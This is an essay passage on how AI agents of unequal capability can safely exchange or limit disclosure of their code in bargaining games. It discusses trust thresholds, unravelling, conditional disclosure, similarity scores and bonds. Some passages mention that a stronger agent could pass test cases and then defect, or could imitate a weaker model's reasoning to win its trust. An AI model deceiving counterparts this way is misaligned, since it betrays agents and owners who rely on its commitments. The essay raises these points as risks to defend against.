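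Such a test would also need newer models. By October 2026, *SWE-Duel* (2026), a programming tournament between AI agents, was using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.7 Code, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. These supersede Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-v3.2, GPT-5 and older OpenAI models such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Companies have released stronger models since. Newer models probably read code more accurately than the SPARC scores suggest. They may also make better use of what they read, in which case the modest gains from deception and disclosure in these experiments would be a poor guide to what a stronger agent could now achieve.

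## Refusing the exchange or limiting what is shown

Without direct experiments to go by, a weaker agent or its owner has to weigh the risks of an exchange. The agent can refuse, show only part of its program, or ask the stronger agent to show more in return.

### How much trust the exchange requires

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the weaker agent should cooperate on trust only if the probability that the stronger agent will cooperate in return exceeds one third.

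For other payoffs, let *G* be how much the weaker agent gains over its security level if both cooperate, and *L* how far it falls below that level if only the other side defects. Cooperation is worthwhile if *qG* exceeds (1 − *q*)*L*, or equivalently if *q* exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*). In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, *G* is 2 and *L* is 1.

Disclosure may also harm the weaker agent even if the stronger agent keeps its word. If the retailer's code reveals its price limit, the seller can use that limit in every later sale. If exposure reduces the weaker agent's payoff by *E* whatever the stronger agent does, the threshold rises to (*L* + *E*)/(*G* + *L*).

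| Gain from agreement (*G*) | Loss if the other side defects (*L*) | Cost of exposure (*E*) | *q* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 100%, so the agent should refuse |

A valuable agreement can justify cooperating with a stranger who will probably defect. But even complete trust doesn't justify cooperating if an agent would lose at least as much from exposure as it would gain from the agreement.

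### Why refusal can look like bad news

Refusing to disclose doesn't always prevent a deal. In the earlier bargaining example, a retailer with sealed code who would pay up to $100 still bought the unit for $95, saving $5. But refusing is risky because the other side may draw conclusions from it.

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom modelled players who can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. Suppose agents offer a service that is worth $100, $60 or $20 to a customer, with equal probability, and an agent's code would prove which. Customers pay what they expect the service to be worth. If no agent disclosed its code, they would pay $60. The $100 agents would then do better to disclose, and the services of the remaining agents would be worth $40 on average. The $60 agents would then disclose too, so customers would conclude that any agent still refusing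 offered a $20 service. Economists call this unravelling. By the same logic, a stronger agent may take a refusal to show code as a sign that the code is written to defect.

The inference is weaker if some agents can't disclose, perhaps because they run on a rented model whose weights belong to someone else. Suppose half the agents at each value can't disclose, and customers can't tell which half. The $100 and $60 agents that can disclose still do so, but the silent group now includes agents of every value and is worth $50 on average. A retailer could get some of this protection by adopting a general rule against sharing code, because a refusal would then reveal little about any particular agent. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) mentions other known obstacles to unravelling, such as the cost of disclosing and an audience that doesn't draw the inference.

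### When full disclosure gives away the whole gain

Unravelling also requires that every silent group include someone who would do better by being identified. This condition fails for buyers when the seller names a single price. If a retailer proved the most it would pay, the seller would charge exactly that and the retailer would gain nothing from the purchase, so it has no reason to reveal its limit.

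Ali and colleagues studied cases like this, in which full disclosure never benefits the player who discloses. They compared voluntary disclosure, in which that player decides what to show once it knows its own position, with an ideal in which it commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal. Under some further conditions, any average payoffs possible with such a rule are also possible, at least approximately, with voluntary disclosure.

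The retailer can therefore gain by disclosing a little. In the earlier example, the seller's minimum was $85 and it thought every limit from $85 to $105 equally likely. It asked for $95, and retailers with lower limits missed out. Suppose those retailers prove that their limit is below $95, and nothing more. The seller's best price for them is $90, so those with limits from $90 to $95 can buy. The retailers that prove nothing still pay $95. Retailers with limits below $90 could then prove that too, and so on. If this is repeated indefinitely, the averages are as follows.

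| What the retailer shows | Retailer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Its exact limit | $0 | $10.00 |
| Only the range its limit falls in | $3.33 | $6.67 |

Both sides do better with ranges than with silence, but there is another equilibrium in which the seller responds to any vague evidence by asking for the highest price consistent with it, and to silence by asking for $105. Retailers can then do no better than reveal their exact limits, and they keep nothing, compared with the $2.50 they averaged without the option to disclose. Ali and colleagues find a similar range of outcomes in insurance, where customers might show an insurer their genetic tests.

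A retailer can prove that its price limit is within a range without understanding the seller's program, so this way of limiting disclosure suits an agent that is bad at reading code. The retailer still has to choose the range well, because if it proves that its limit is between $99 and $101, the seller will ask for at least $99.

### Disclosing only on conditions

Evidence that would win an agreement sometimes also reveals information that the other side could exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, give the example of two countries about to go to war over a territory. The first country offers to split it, not knowing whether the second has a strong army or a weak one. If its army is strong, the second country could get a better offer by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak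 point.

Suppose the first country would gain 3 from a surprise attack on the right place and lose 4 from an attack on the wrong one. A guess with even odds would lose 0.5 on average, so it doesn't attack without the inspectors' report. If an attack would do the strong country enough harm, it keeps the inspectors out. The first country then makes an offer suited to a weak opponent, the strong country rejects it, and they fight. An agent's code can combine information in the same way if the lines that show it will pay also contain its highest price.

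*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) proposes programs that disclose private information only if the other side's program meets a condition. Each program examines the other, then decides what to disclose and how to act. The second country's program could admit inspectors only if the first country's program would offer a fair split and leave the weak point alone.

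Their main theorem applies to any outcome the players could reach by following a joint plan, which may use a shared random signal. Some equilibrium produces that outcome if each player, whatever its private information, expects to do at least as well under the plan as it could against the harshest punishment the other side can inflict while keeping its own information secret. In the equilibrium they construct, each program discloses its information and follows the plan if it meets the expected program. Otherwise, it withholds its information and punishes the other side.

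The theorem assumes that programs can recognise each other, that they bind their owners, that nobody can disclose false information, and that both sides trust the random signal. To relax the need for an exact match, DiGiovanni and Clifton use a program, modelled on Oesterheld's, that simulates the other program but sometimes discloses or cooperates without waiting for the result. A player that deviates can gain from this, but if the program has a 1% chance of skipping the check, the gain is at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

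A weaker agent can use such a program safely, but may not reach an agreement with it. If the weaker agent can't tell whether the stronger agent's program meets the condition, it discloses nothing and is no better off than if it had refused. DiGiovanni and Clifton themselves doubt that separately trained neural networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated.

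Sharing the program can also reveal the private information before any condition applies. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information in a separate part of the code. The retailer could show its rule for paying on delivery and hide the file that contains its price limit. A neutral inspector, or copies of both agents inside a sealed box, could read everything and report only whether each side meets the other's conditions. Methods for computing on scrambled code might do the same without showing either program to anyone.

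### Showing only a similarity score

Agents can cooperate even when the exchange reveals much less than their code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies two programs that see only a number measuring how differently they make the decision at hand.

Their example uses a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each side chooses a threshold for its program. Each program then receives a number equal to the difference between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. It cooperates if that number is no higher than its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate.

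Suppose one side lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The difference is now 0.1, so its program defects whenever its error is above 0.8, which is 20% of the time. The other program defects whenever its error is above 0.9, which is 10% of the time. The first side gains 1 each time it defects and loses 3 each time the other program does, so lowering the threshold changes its average payoff by 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.

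With a suitable score, this method can support every outcome that full disclosure can. In some symmetric games, including this one, if the score also meets a few natural conditions, the best equilibrium gives both sides equal payoffs, because a side that received less could submit a copy of the other's program. The weaker agent would then not have to race to commit. The result doesn't cover haggling over a price, where the buyer and seller have different roles.

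Oesterheld and colleagues also trained neural networks to play a more complicated version of the game, with scores of −1 for full cooperation and −5 for full defection. Without preparation, the networks learned to defect in almost every run. When the researchers first trained each network to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs learned to cooperate partially. The average score across all 28 pairs was −2.77.

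Comparing a score with a threshold takes almost no ability, so a weaker agent can do it as well as a stronger one. But the weaker agent has to trust the score. Oesterheld and colleagues assume the score is credible, perhaps because a mediator supplies it. If the mediator calculates the score from test cases, a stronger agent could match the weaker agent's behaviour in the tests and then defect in the real game.

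Experiments with language models suggest that this is a serious weakness. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score for how similar they were to their opponent in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but less often at higher scores.

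Many of the models reasoned that a similar opponent would probably make the same choice. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, since neither choice causes the other. It is a bad reason if the score is meaningless. When the researchers said the score came from die rolls or coin tosses, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognised the score as noise, but sometimes still cooperated when it was 100%.

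Models also overrated their similarity to other models when they judged it for themselves. They gave high scores to models whose answers to a very difficult exam often differed from their own, especially when they could read the other model's explanations. A stronger agent could probably win such a model's trust by writing explanations that resemble that model's reasoning.

### Receiving a belief about the other program

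Duclaux and colleagues tested how much information programs need to cooperate. Each program in their simulations received a probability for each of the eight programs its opponent could be. The researchers measured transparency as the share, from 0 to 1, of the uncertainty about the opponent that this information removed. They also varied the programs' caution, which is the minimum probability a program must assign to facing an opponent it would cooperate with before it cooperates.

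At each level of caution, full cooperation became possible at a sharp threshold of transparency. With a caution of 0.8 and information based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency. These results assume that certain proofs are too long for the programs to find, which nobody has established. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but without a single threshold.

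The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1, so *G* is 2 and *L* is 1, and the trust threshold is again one third. A caution of 0.8 is much stricter than this threshold, and it prevented cooperation at levels of transparency where less cautious programs cooperated. But a less cautious program may cooperate with a defector if it receives misleading probabilities.

Both players in these simulations had equally good information, unlike agents when only one can understand the other's code. Agreeing that each side will show half of its code doesn't help a weaker agent that can't use the half it receives, because the stronger agent could still defect unnoticed. The weaker agent needs information it can use, even if there is less of it, such as a reliable record of how the stronger agent has behaved in similar deals.

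### Unequal terms

When two agents of unequal capability exchange their complete code, the terms are only formally equal. Fairer terms would require more from the stronger agent. For example, a stronger supplier could provide a short program that controls whether it ships, with a proof attached, while the weaker retailer shows only its rule for paying. The stronger agent has a reason to accept these terms if the agreement is worth more to it than the extra work and exposure.

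The stronger agent could also post a bond, which it forfeits to the weaker agent if it defects while the weaker agent cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a bond of 1 raises the weaker agent's worst payoff from cooperating to its security level of 1, which it could guarantee itself by defecting. But the stronger agent would still get more by defecting (5 − 1 = 4) than by cooperating (3).

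A bond of more than 2 removes that temptation. The weaker agent can then submit a program that always cooperates. The stronger agent reads it and cooperates too, because that gives it the highest payoff. One-way reading is enough for an agreement because the stronger agent can check the weaker agent's program and the weaker agent can rely on the bond.

Whoever holds the bond needs to know what the stronger agent did, but doesn't need to understand its code. A bond works well for a missed delivery but badly for poor advice, where it may be hard to tell whether the stronger agent defected. It also doesn't compensate the weaker agent if the stronger one keeps this agreement but uses its knowledge of the weaker agent's code in later deals.

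Dividing the deal into stages reduces the risk without a bond. Suppose the agents play ten rounds for a tenth of the payoffs each, and the weaker agent stops cooperating after the first defection. Against an agent that always defects, it gets nothing in the first round and 0.1 in each of the other nine, or 0.9 in total. Against one that always cooperates in return, it gets 3. It should therefore start cooperating if 3*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*) is greater than 1, which is true when *q* is above only about 5%. If the stronger agent defects only in the last round, the weaker agent still earns 2.7. Stages protect secrets less well, since an agent that reveals its price limit in the first round can't take it back.

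### Who holds back in unequal partnerships

An experiment with people suggests that the side with the advantage may be reluctant even to start sharing. In Ganglmair and Holcomb's *When Goliath Shares with David* (2026), 118 students at the University of Texas at Dallas played a game about sharing ideas with a competitor. Player A started with more ideas than player B and first decided whether to share them. The players then took turns. On each turn, the active player had a 90% chance of getting a new idea and could share it or keep it. The match ended when a player failed to get an idea or kept one. Players earned more for having more ideas, and also for having more than their competitor.

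If A shares first, it loses its lead. If A had three ideas and B had none, A would earn about $1.68 by keeping them. By sharing them, it could expect only about $1.58, even if both players shared everything from then on. If A had two ideas and B had none, the figures would be $1.27 and $1.50. The theory therefore predicts that A will share when it has two more ideas than B, but not when it has three more.

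| A's initial ideas | B's initial ideas | How often A shared first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 79.6% |
| 2 | 0 | 79.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 94.7% |
| 3 | 0 | 64.4% |

A fifth group, in which A had one idea and B had none, served as a baseline. As predicted, only the largest gap reduced sharing, though far more people shared than the theory predicts. The drop came mainly from players who were generally reluctant to share. Only 37% of them shared when the gap was largest. Players were more likely to share if they expected B to reciprocate. Once A had shared, the initial gap had no detectable effect on how long the exchange lasted.

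The drop from 94.7% to 64.4% is large, but each version of the game had only two independent groups of players, and the drop narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance under the most conservative test (*p* = 0.056). The players also differed in knowledge, not ability. B could use any idea it received, whereas a weaker agent may be unable to use the code it is shown.

Ganglmair and Holcomb suggest making the first step easier with pilot projects, phased disclosure, or investments that show the other partner's commitment, but they did not test any of these. If AI agents behave similarly, a weaker agent that starts by demanding the stronger agent's complete program is likely to get nothing. It would do better to ask first for the short piece of code that controls the promise. The stronger agent loses less by revealing that code, and it is the part the weaker agent is most likely to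 understand.
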